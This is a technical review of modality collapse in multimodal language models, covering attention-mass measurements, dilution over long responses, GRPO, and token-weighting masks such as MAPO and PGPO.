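# Token weighting and attention losses against modality collapse in multimodal models, and when they fail

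## How a multimodal model reads its source, and what modality collapse is

A multimodal language model accepts a recording, an image or a video along with text, and replies in text. It can receive that extra input and still answer mostly from text. In an example from *Escape the Language Prior* (Xiao, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the starting model received a recording of a horse-drawn wagon, described a rhythmic clattering, matched the description to steel wheels on rail joints, and answered "Train".

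Researchers have tried to prevent modality collapse during training in two ways. One gives more weight to the output tokens that depend most on the recording, and the other adds a loss term that penalises low attention to the recording. But weighting those tokens more heavily does not necessarily keep the model attending to the recording later, when it compares the candidate answers.

### From a recording to tokens

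A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). To make such a model accept sound or images, developers mostly follow one recipe, described in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026). An encoder turns the recording or image into a series of vectors. A learned projection then maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The result is a block of source tokens sitting in the same sequence as the text of the question. (The "source" here is the non-text input that the answer is supposed to rest on.)

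A source token is a vector that represents a stretch of sound or a patch of image. The model cannot output this vector because its output vocabulary contains only text. When the model describes a sound as "clattering", the word keeps only a little of the information in the audio vectors. Those vectors remain in the sequence, so the model can attend to them at any later step.

It does so through attention. The model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the position $t$ where the model is about to produce a token, a head computes a query vector $q_t$. Every position $j$ that the head can see, whether source or text, has a key vector $k_j$. The head scores each match and turns the scores into attention weights:

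$$z_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,j})}{\sum_i \exp(z_{t,i})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The head gathers information from each position in proportion to that position's weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so more weight on text leaves less for the source.

The model writes its response one token at a time. Given the prompt $x$, which includes the source, and the tokens $y_{<t}$ it has already written, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole response of $T$ tokens is the product $\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current parameters $\theta$. The source block stays the same as the response grows, so the model's own tokens make up an increasing share of the text.

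On a multiple-choice question, a model trained to reason at length tends to describe the source first (the caption stage) and then compare the options (the answer comparison). The wagon response followed this order. When the model ruled out "Automobile" and "Aeroplane", it could draw on both the recording and its own sentence about clattering.

### Attention mass

To see which of the two a model draws on, Xiao and colleagues add up the attention weights that land on the source. If $S$ is the set of source positions, the attention mass of head $h$ in layer $l$ at step $t$ is

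$$m_t^{(l,h)} = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{t,j}^{(l,h)}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. A model has many heads in many layers, so this gives a large table of numbers for every token. To get a single figure, Xiao and colleagues take the highest-scoring head in each layer and average over a chosen set of layers $L_{\text{tgt}}$:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|L_{\text{tgt}}|} \sum_{l \in L_{\text{tgt}}} \max_h \, m_t^{(l,h)}$$

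In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues set $L_{\text{tgt}}$ to the last five of the model's 48 layers. They take the maximum over heads because they find that particular heads specialise in routing information from the source. This choice affects how grounded a layer looks. If a layer has four heads with masses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.70, it looks well grounded by the maximum, 0.70, but rather text-bound by the mean, 0.20. They also acknowledge that attention mass is only a proxy, since it measures where the weights go and not whether the information changed the answer.

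### The language prior

The language prior is what the model would predict from text alone, including the question, the options and whatever it has already written. It is useful most of the time, because the model needs it to write grammatically and can use it to finish "a low-frequency" with a plausible noun without the recording. It causes trouble when it supplies an answer that should have come from the source.

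Multimodal models can answer many benchmark questions without seeing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell the models that the images were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and often described images that did not exist. The researchers then fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

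These figures reflect the benchmarks at least as much as the models. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it, so the prior cannot answer some questions. A model that guesses well without an image may also still use the image when it has one. A better test gives the model text that conflicts with the source.

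Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, tested models on 620 video clips in which the words suggest one sentiment and the face or voice suggests the opposite, as in sarcasm. The models had to judge whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative, first from the muted video alone and then with the transcript added. Adding the transcript lowered accuracy by 46.1 percentage points for InternVL3, 47.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and 53.1 for LLaVA-OneVision, all open vision-language models. An inability to interpret the video does not explain the drop, since each model did far better on the muted clips. However, the researchers kept only clips whose transcripts mislead text-only models, and reversing a text-only model's answers would score 94.4% on them. The results therefore show how the models perform when words and faces conflict, but give little indication of how often such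 conflicts occur.

Audio models have the same weakness, and one comparison suggests that it is related to the format of the evidence. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), when a text contradicted a recording, Gemini followed the text in 16.6% of cases. With a transcript of the same words in place of the recording, Gemini followed the contradicting text in 1.6% of cases.

Models do worse with cues that exist only in the voice. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven audio models could name the emotion in a voice when both the spoken words and the prompt suggested a different one. No model got more than 3.4% right, while guessing uniformly among four emotions would give 25%. Qwen3-Omni, the model family that Xiao and colleagues train, got 0.1%. People also found the voices hard, but they got 51.7% right in a check on 100 items.

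A model's attention weights may not show how strongly text dominates its behaviour. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average text token drew 33 times as much attention as the average image token. For Qwen2-Audio, the ratio was only 1.16. Yet Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) chose Qwen2-Audio to analyse in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* because it had the strongest bias towards text of the models that passed their screening. The two teams used different tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

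### Two meanings of "modality collapse"

Researchers use the term "modality collapse" for at least two different failures. The older use concerns fusion networks, which combine several inputs into one prediction. Each input $x_i$ has its own encoder $f_i$, a fusion network $\varphi$ merges the encoders' outputs, and a classifier $g$ makes the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = g\big(\varphi(f_1(x_1), \dots, f_m(x_m))\big)$$

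Such a network can learn during training to rely on some of its inputs and ignore the others. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) traces this to shared neurons. A neuron in the fusion network may respond both to a useful feature of one input, say a laboratory result, and to a noisy feature of another, say a clinical note. Training then cannot strengthen the useful feature without also passing on the noise. The noise cancels out what was useful in the notes, and the network ends up ignoring them.

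Why would neurons be shared in this way when the network could keep the features apart? Chaudhuri and colleagues point to a known tendency of neural networks towards low-rank solutions: the training updates come to lie along a small number of independent directions, so features have to double up. They also derive a lower bound on the share of neurons that mix inputs,

$$p \ge m(m-1)\,\frac{(\dim f_{\min})^2}{\left(\sum_i \dim f_i\right)^2}$$

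where $m$ is the number of inputs and $f_{\min}$ is the encoder with the smallest output. They describe this as quadratic growth in $m$. With encoders of equal size, however, the bound reduces to $1 - 1/m$, which goes from one half for two inputs to two thirds for three and then levels off. The direction of the claim survives, but the growth is a good deal gentler than "quadratic" suggests.

Experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, mainly on a public collection of hospital records, fit the shared-neuron account. When they gave the neglected input more weight to force the network to use it, the rank of the merged representation dropped sharply, below that of an encoder trained on a single input. Two remedies kept the rank up. One trains the encoder of the neglected input to imitate the encoder of the input the network still uses. The other adds a small network to each encoder and trains the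 encoders so that a second network cannot tell which input a feature came from. With this second remedy, and with some inputs missing at random, the score for predicting patient deaths rose from 0.824 to 0.853, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *MiMIC* (2026) cites other researchers who attribute this kind of collapse to conflicting gradients or biased datasets, and the shared-neuron account does not rule out either cause.

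The newer use of the term applies to models that write long responses. Xiao and colleagues use "late-stage modality collapse" to describe a model that attends to the source at first, then shifts to its own generated text within the same response. The model's weights stay the same, but it uses the recording in the caption stage and stops using it during the answer comparison. Rebuilding the encoders therefore doesn't address the cause, since the model received the source information and used it for a while. Token weighting and attention losses are meant to counter this late-stage form, which is what "collapse" means from here on unless otherwise specified.

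Late-stage collapse happens over hundreds of predictions. Wang and colleagues also describe a late collapse, but that one happens within a single prediction, in the last third of the model's layers, where the merged representation lines up more closely with what the model computes from text alone.

Models also differ in how far they prefer text to the source. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of reasoning models that rely more on what they wrote than on what they see, Qwen3.5-9B had a recovery rate of 57.3% when the evidence was an image and 96.1% when it was a paired text. On the same kind of test, Qwen3.6-35B had a higher recovery rate with the image (78.6%) than with the text (69.7%).

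### GRPO

Most of the methods that try to prevent late-stage collapse modify a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ complete responses, known as rollouts. Xiao and colleagues use eight. A reward function scores each rollout, and GRPO compares the score $r^{(g)}$ of rollout $g$ with the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

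$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Ignoring $\delta$, each correct rollout then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

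Training then makes the tokens of good rollouts more probable and those of bad rollouts less probable. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it had when the model sampled the rollout. For one rollout of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\!\Big(\rho_t \hat{A},\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\Big)$$

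The clipping keeps the steps small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20% in a good rollout or fallen by 20% in a bad one.

A second term, the KL penalty, keeps the model from drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is the average of $u_t - \log u_t - 1$ over the rollout, where $u_t$ is the frozen copy's probability of token $t$ divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities match for every token and positive otherwise. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$, and Xiao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.002.

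Token weighting is meant to change the factor $1/T$. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole rollout and applies it to every token with the same weight. If a rollout ends in "Train" and scores badly, GRPO penalizes "clattering", which was a fair description, with the same coefficient as the step from clattering to rails and every "the" and "because". The loss also contains no term that refers to the recording. The reward in Xiao and colleagues' setup checks the final answer, the format, and whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. A rollout that guesses the right option from the text can therefore score as well as one that reaches it from the sound.

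## How attention to the source falls during a long response

As a response gets longer, the attention mass on the source usually falls, partly because the source makes up a smaller share of the tokens. Suppose a recording takes up 300 tokens, the text takes up 100, and a head gives every token the same weight. The attention mass on the recording is then 300/400, or 0.75. After the model writes another 500 tokens, the mass is 300/900, or 0.33, even though the head still weights all tokens equally. Researchers call this dilution. A fall in attention mass therefore doesn't show whether the head has started giving recording tokens less weight than text tokens or the model has only written more text.

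### Correcting for the number of tokens

To tell the two cases apart, Xiao and colleagues divide the attention on each side by the number of keys there. Their per-key attention preference, which they use to compare attention before and after the turn to answer comparison, is

$$q = \log \frac{m / K_{\text{source}}}{(1-m) / K_{\text{text}}}$$

$m$ is the attention mass, $K_{\text{source}}$ is the number of source tokens, and $K_{\text{text}}$ is the number of other tokens the head can see. The number $q$ is unrelated to the query vector $q_t$. In the example, every token gets a weight of 0.0025 at first and about 0.0011 later, so the ratio is 1 and $q$ is 0 both times. If the mass had dropped to 0.20 instead of 0.33, each source token would have received half as much attention as a text token, and $q$ would have been about −0.69.

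Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, work out how fast dilution proceeds. Take the attention scores after exponentiation but before the head normalises them to add up to 1. If the image tokens together never exceed a total of $\beta$, and the average text token gets at least $\mu$, then after $t$ text tokens

$$m \le \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}$$

so the mass eventually falls at least as fast as $1/t$. They checked this by asking Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to describe photographs in extreme detail, as if for a painter who couldn't see them. The mass did fall roughly as $1/t$, which is also what a constant $q$ would produce. Later the decline levelled off, with the text drawing nearly 100 times as much attention as the image. Huang and colleagues treat this plateau as a trap for the visual signal. But the text kept growing while its combined share stayed the same, so the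 average text token was losing ground to the average image token. By the per-key measure, the preference for the image was rising.

A real change in preference must have another cause. The model computes the source keys once, so their scores can change only if the query changes. *GeoReason* (2026), a study of segmentation in satellite and aerial images, distinguishes between competition from added reasoning tokens and drift of the query away from the visual evidence. The preference can also fall because the new text matches the query better than the old text did.

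The correction also has limits. Wu and colleagues found that text tokens drew 33 times as much attention per token as image tokens in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This ratio is nearly the inverse of the corrected measure and corresponds to a $q$ of about −3.5. Yet the image tokens in those layers still drew 54.4% of the total attention on the input, because there were so many of them. When Wu and colleagues fed Qwen2-Audio the same audio tokens ten times over, which added no information, the ratio rose from 1.16 to 8.70. So $q$ works well within one response, where the source block keeps its size, but is a poor way to compare models that split a recording into different numbers of tokens.

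### How far attention falls

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked attention in eight open vision-language models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on four image benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept growing. The pattern held whether they averaged over all layers and heads or took the highest value among them. In the audio responses that Xiao and colleagues plot, attention to the audio ends up near zero.

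Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, examined whether models also lose attention to the part of the image needed for the answer. They took 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (images altered to mislead) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions). Annotators drew boxes around the relevant regions. Three reasoning models answered the questions: Qwen3-VL-Thinking with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

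Between the first reasoning token and the last answer token, total attention to the image fell in 94.3–100% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. Attention to the boxed evidence fell in 83.5–100%. On average the evidence lost between 56.8% and 90.8% of its attention. (The main text of *Don't Blink* gives 53.3% as the minimum, apparently from rounded figures.)

Raghu and Pandev conclude that the models disengage from the evidence rather than merely redistributing their attention. Their results don't establish this, because dilution lowers the mass on every source token, including the evidence. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMMU-Pro, total visual mass fell from 0.099 to 0.009. A twelvefold growth in text, say from 200 to 2,400 tokens, would produce the same drop with no change in preference, and the models were allowed up to 8,192 new tokens. In both Qwen models, the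 remaining visual attention was more concentrated on the evidence at the end than at the start. Raghu and Pandev do not report a per-key preference, so we can't tell how much of the decline is dilution.

The choice of layers also affects the result. Raghu and Pandev used a separate set of 100 images to find the layers whose attention best separates evidence from the rest of the picture. These were layers 0–5 in the Qwen models and 15–20 in GLM. Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention to the image is strongest in the intermediate layers of Qwen3-VL models. These findings are compatible because a layer can attend heavily to an image without singling out the right region.

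Both groups find that the source matters little in the final layers. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image from roughly the last five layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy on LogicVista, a test of visual logic puzzles, fell from 51.6% to 51.1%. Removing it from the last fifteen cut accuracy to 25.7%. This is a reason for some caution about Xiao and colleagues' measurements of attention mass, which come from the last five layers, although their model works on audio and may be organised differently.

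The image's influence on the model's predictions falls too. *ReMAP* (2026) held a model's written reasoning fixed, scrambled the patches of the image, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. On V\*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, the top token changed at 15.4% of positions in the first eighth of the reasoning and 2.4% in the last. The drop was similar on BLINK (13.3% to 2.5%) and smaller on MuirBench (7.4% to 2.0%). The image can still matter late in the response, since the few affected tokens may include the one that gives the answer.

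### When the model reads the source

Attention varies considerably from word to word, which these averages don't show. In examples from *VisionPulse* (2026), attention to the image is low when the model writes "so" and rises when it writes "square".

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tested whether such peaks matter. They gave four models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and had them answer in a fixed format that named the fruit first and then gave the puzzle's answer. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the peak moved with the fruit's name. With two questions about one chart, the models attended to the chart twice, so attention can recover within a response when the task requires it.

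They then blocked attention to the image at chosen points in the response. Blocking it only for the current token is not enough, because neighbouring tokens may have picked up image information and can pass it on. Their stricter version blocks it for every token after the image. Applying this block while LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit reduced accuracy from 64.9% to 15.0%, whereas applying it only during the lead-in words ("the fruit in the image is") gave an accuracy of 70.9%. The other three models showed the same contrast, with smaller drops.

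Accuracy stayed above zero partly because the models guessed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often answered "apple" or "banana". A smaller model gave nouns from the puzzle, such as "money", as the fruit. Some Qwen responses named a fruit, then gave a corrected answer after the block ended.

Raw attention can be misleading. In some models, the first token of the input, a formatting marker with no content, drew about 0.3 of all attention, yet blocking it throughout the response did no harm. Gupta and colleagues show that a model reads the source at particular words, but the responses in the fruit task were at most 25 tokens long, so their results do not show how this changes over hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

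### When the decline does harm

If a model reads the source when it needs to, low attention the rest of the time may cost nothing. Take a geometry problem whose diagram shows a right triangle with sides of 6 and 8. Once the model has written down the two lengths and the right angle, it can work out the hypotenuse from the text alone. In general, if $s$ is the source, $x_{\text{text}}$ the question and $c$ what the model has already written, the source is redundant for an answer $a$ when

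$$P(a \mid s, c, x_{\text{text}}) = P(a \mid c, x_{\text{text}})$$

Symbolic tasks often come close to this because the answer depends on only a few numbers and relations. The wagon recording does not, because "rhythmic clattering" fits both a wagon and a train. The equation also depends on the model having read $c$ correctly. If the model misreads 8 as 3, correct algebra will give the wrong answer, and only another look at the diagram can fix it.

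A direct test is to remove the source partway through the response. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this with QVQ-72B-Preview on MathVista, after discarding the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without the image. Removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Sun and colleagues interpret the small drop at the halfway point as over-reliance on text, but it would also be expected if the model had already extracted the facts it needed.

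Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image after a fixed number of generated tokens, and the cost depended heavily on the benchmark. These are the accuracies (%) for Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Removed after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| WeMath | 74.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| MMStar | 62.3 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
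| HallusionBench | 75.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

The later columns look better than they should, because many responses had already ended by then. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote only 109 tokens on average. The test is also lenient because Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the image tokens but kept the internal vectors of the text written so far, which the model had computed while it still had the image. Sun and colleagues instead made the model reprocess its own text without the image, so that only the words carried over.

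Xiao and colleagues used the stricter procedure on audio. They took 200 questions that their starting model got wrong without the recording, and had it continue from the first part of its own response, with or without the audio. Removing the recording lowered accuracy by 17 points after a quarter of the response, 14 after a third and 6 after half. So by the halfway point the model's own description had replaced much of the recording, but not all of it.

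Showing the source again helps a little. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), reinserting the image at regular intervals beat ordinary reasoning by about 1.5%. The paper calls visual forgetting the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning, but a gain this small is weak evidence for that claim.

### Confident answers with little visual attention

Can low attention at least serve as a warning sign? Raghu and Pandev tested this by combining it with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means a confident model. They fitted

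$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_V V + \beta_{EV}\, E V + \beta_L L$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, $E$ the average entropy of the response, $V$ the visual attention accumulated during the reasoning and $L$ the length. $E$, $V$ and $L$ are in standard deviations from the mean. When a response is both confident and visually disengaged, $E$ and $V$ are both negative and their product is positive. A negative $\beta_{EV}$ then lowers the odds of a correct answer beyond what confidence and attention predict separately.

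On MMMU-Pro the coefficient was −0.41 for GLM (confidence interval −0.87 to −0.07) and −0.61 for the larger Qwen model (−1.36 to −0.14). Both intervals exclude zero but are wide. For a response one standard deviation below average on both measures, this term multiplies the odds of being right by about 0.66 for GLM and 0.54 for the Qwen model. On MathVista the coefficients were near zero or slightly positive, as expected from the triangle example.

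Raghu and Pandev then tested visual attention as a veto. Their monitor accepted the 90% of answers that looked safest by entropy, rejected the 5% of those with the least visual attention, and then relaxed the entropy threshold until it accepted 90% again. They fitted the monitor on one benchmark and tested it on another, giving 18 combinations across the three models. The veto reduced errors in 6 combinations and increased them in 12. With GLM, the error rate among accepted answers fell by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro and rose by 1.9 on MathVista.

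They report that the sign of $\beta_{EV}$ perfectly predicts where the veto helps, but this seems doubtful. Their table lists three pairings of model and test benchmark that improved. Each pairing has two fitting benchmarks, so the three account for all six successes. The larger Qwen model on MMMU-Pro is not in the table, so it appears to be among the failures despite its −0.61 coefficient.

The study is also correlational, as Raghu and Pandev acknowledge. A hard question could lower visual attention and cause an error without the one leading to the other, and the model controls for length but not for difficulty. On HallusionBench, responses that ended in a wrong answer had less visual attention from the very first reasoning token, before any decline could have set in. Nor does low attention show that the image was unnecessary. When Wu and colleagues sorted MMMU-Pro questions by how strongly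 LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text tokens, removing the image did the most damage in the most text-dominated group, where accuracy fell from 30% to 10%. (The reverse also happens: a model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly.)

Gupta and colleagues intervened on attention in a task where a caption contradicts a picture about where two objects are and the model has to report both versions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right 21.3% of the time. Multiplying its attention to the image throughout the response lowered this to 8.6%. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when they boosted the image only as the model began to state the picture's version, and the caption only as it began to state the caption's version.

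## Modality relevance masks: scoring tokens and weighting them

A modality relevance mask is a set of weights, one for each token of a response, that replaces the uniform factor $1/T$ in GRPO's loss. Xiao and colleagues use one in their audio method, Modality-Aware Policy Optimization (MAPO), and several teams have built similar masks for images. These methods all work in much the same way. The model writes a response, then processes it again with the audio or image removed or damaged. The method scores each token by how much its prediction changed, then converts the scores into weights that multiply the tokens' terms in the loss.

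The second pass is quick because the tokens already exist and the model can process them in parallel. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured about 10% extra training time for their image method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO).

### MAPO's score: a difference in entropy

The entropy of a distribution $p$ over the vocabulary is

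$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

It is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and $\log n$ when the model spreads its probability evenly over $n$ tokens. MAPO's score for the token at position $t$ is the entropy without the recording minus the entropy with it:

$$\Delta h_t = H\big(\pi_{\text{text}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{text}})\big) - H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)$$

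Suppose the model has generated "I can hear a rhythmic". Without the recording, it might assign equal probability to eight possible next words, an entropy of 2.08 nats. With the recording, it may assign nearly all the probability to "clattering", so the score, which is the drop in entropy, is about 2. For the "of" in "kind of", both entropies are close to zero, and so is the score. A recording can also increase the entropy, which makes the score negative. MAPO uses the absolute value, so those tokens also count as dependent on the recording.

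Both predictions use the same prefix $y_{<t}$, including any description of the sound that the model has already written. When the model repeats "clattering" a few sentences later, the text-only model can probably predict the word just as well, so the score is low. Because the score measures only what the recording adds to the prediction at that step, a word about sound can easily score zero.

During training, $\pi_{\text{text}}$ is the frozen base model, which GRPO already keeps in memory for the KL penalty. This saves memory but mixes two effects. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, the score is the sum of

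$$\big[H(\pi_{\text{ref}} \text{ without audio}) - H(\pi_{\text{ref}} \text{ with audio})\big] + \big[H(\pi_{\text{ref}} \text{ with audio}) - H(\pi_\theta \text{ with audio})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the recording on the base model, and the second is the effect of training. If training has made the model more certain of a connective such as "therefore", that token gets a higher score even though the recording played no part. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in their diagnostic plots by using one fixed model for both terms. Their method also allows a reference that follows the current model, but their experiments use a frozen reference.

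### KL divergence, and what an entropy difference misses

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is but not which tokens it favours. Suppose each option in the wagon question is a single token, and the model gives "Train" a probability of 0.9 and "Horse-drawn wagon" 0.1 without the recording, but 0.1 and 0.9 with it. The recording reverses the model's answer, but both distributions have an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the score is 0, the same as for the "of" in "kind of".

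Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, raise this objection to entropy differences in general. Their image method, Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), scores tokens by KL divergence instead. With $p$ for the prediction with the source and $q$ for the prediction without it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

For the wagon this is $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 1.76 nats. KL divergence is also never negative, so there is no sign to discard.

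The two scores are closely related. A little algebra gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \big[H(q) - H(p)\big] + \sum_v \big(q(v) - p(v)\big) \log q(v)$$

The bracket is the entropy difference, and the sum measures how much probability has moved away from the tokens that the text favoured. The sum is zero when the text favours no token over the others, which is roughly the "clattering" case, so the two scores agree there. In the wagon case, the sum accounts for the whole 1.76. It also averages to zero over many recordings, provided that the text-only prediction equals the average of the predictions with each possible recording. The scores can therefore agree on how much recordings matter overall and still disagree on which tokens deserve the weight. Xiao and colleagues did not try a KL score in MAPO, so the practical effect of this disagreement is unknown. But the entropy difference misses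 tokens where the source reverses a confident guess, and those are the most important ones to find when trying to counter the language prior.

In practice PGPO doesn't compute the full sum, which would run over more than 100,000 vocabulary entries at every position. It estimates the divergence from the one token $y_t$ that appears in the response:

$$\hat{D}_t = r - 1 - \log r, \qquad r = \frac{q(y_t)}{p(y_t)}$$

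If the response contains "Horse-drawn wagon", $r$ is 1/9 and the estimate is 1.31. If it contains "Train", $r$ is 9 and the estimate is 5.80. Over many responses, the estimates average to the correct value, 1.76. The answer that the recording makes less likely gets the higher score. This may be useful, because training then strongly lowers the probability of a wrong "Train", but it makes each token's score noisy.

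### Removing the source or damaging it

The methods also differ in the altered input they use for comparison. MAPO removes the recording. PGPO leaves the image tokens in place but blocks attention to them, so the positions of the text tokens do not shift. VPPO divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, blackens each patch with probability 0.5, and takes the KL divergence between the predictions with the intact and the damaged image. About half the image remains visible, so a token that depends only on the gist of the scene can score low.

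Huang and colleagues tested different versions of the score by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each and averaging accuracy over eight benchmarks. Blackened patches gave 57.5%, while pixel noise, blurring and a plain grey image gave 56.4–56.5%. The choice of formula mattered more. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, gave 56.9%, but the drop in the sampled token's probability gave only 50.3%, well below the 55.0% from training without any mask.

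The 50.3% is more likely due to the sign and scale of the probability drop than to its use of a single token. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the single token, because the image can shift probability elsewhere in the vocabulary. But their successful KL score comes from a "low-variance" routine in EasyR1, the training framework that PGPO also uses. If that routine computes the estimate $r - 1 - \log r$, as its name suggests, the KL score also depends on the sampled token alone. The probability drop is negative for tokens that the image makes less likely, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking, while the KL estimate puts them near the top. The drop also gives a low score to a fall from 0.02 to 0.0001, which is tiny as a difference but large as a ratio.

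### Which tokens score high

Few tokens depend much on the source. On geometry problems that require the diagram, Huang and colleagues found that the number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as the score rose, and the average score of a whole response was around 0.09. The high-scoring tokens were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the words in solutions to such problems that nobody could infer without the image, and these words scored higher than the rest.

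Ye and colleagues also had a model describe 5,000 photographs and found that objects the model made up had lower scores on average than objects that were in the picture. This is good evidence that the score tracks grounding, but it also points to a problem with the mask. In a poorly rated response, training should discourage words the model took from its language prior, but the mask gives those words less weight than correct observations in the same response.

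A high score can also be a false alarm. Some predictions change when the image changes in any way at all, even by noise too faint for a person to notice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, found many such tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's solutions to geometry problems. Their method, Perception-Reinforced Policy Optimization, therefore computes two KL divergences. $S_t$ compares the intact image with a heavily masked one, and $S'_t$ compares it with a copy that has slight pixel noise. The corrected score is

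$$R_t = S_t \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{S'_t}{S_t + \eta}\Big)$$

When the constant $\eta$ is small, this is $S_t - S'_t$, or zero if the noise has a larger effect than the masking. A token with $S_t = 2$ scores 1.8 if $S'_t$ is 0.2, but only 0.5 if $S'_t$ is 1.5.

The correction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 61.2% to 62.5%. Accuracy improved on every benchmark in the comparison, but the gain is modest for an extra pass through the model. MAPO has no such correction. The obvious equivalent would use a recording with a little hiss added.

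### From scores to weights

MAPO turns its scores into weights with a softmax, the same function that produces attention weights. It first divides the size of each score by a temperature $\tau_T$ and exponentiates the result:

$$e_t = \exp\!\left(\frac{|\Delta h_t|}{\tau_T}\right), \qquad \tau_T = \tau_{\text{base}} \log(\max(T, 2))$$

It then divides each $e_t$ by the average $\bar{e}$ over the response and caps the outcome at 5:

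$$\tilde\omega_t = \min\!\left(\frac{e_t}{\bar{e}},\; 5\right)$$

Dividing by $\bar{e}$ makes the weights average 1 before the cap applies. The temperature $\tau_T$ controls how sharply the weights differ, and a higher temperature makes them more even. It grows with the logarithm of the response length because Xiao and colleagues wanted stable weights across responses of very different lengths. The policy loss for one response is then a weighted average of the usual token losses $\ell_t$:

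$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\tilde\omega) = \frac{\sum_t \tilde\omega_t\, \ell_t}{\sum_t \tilde\omega_t}$$

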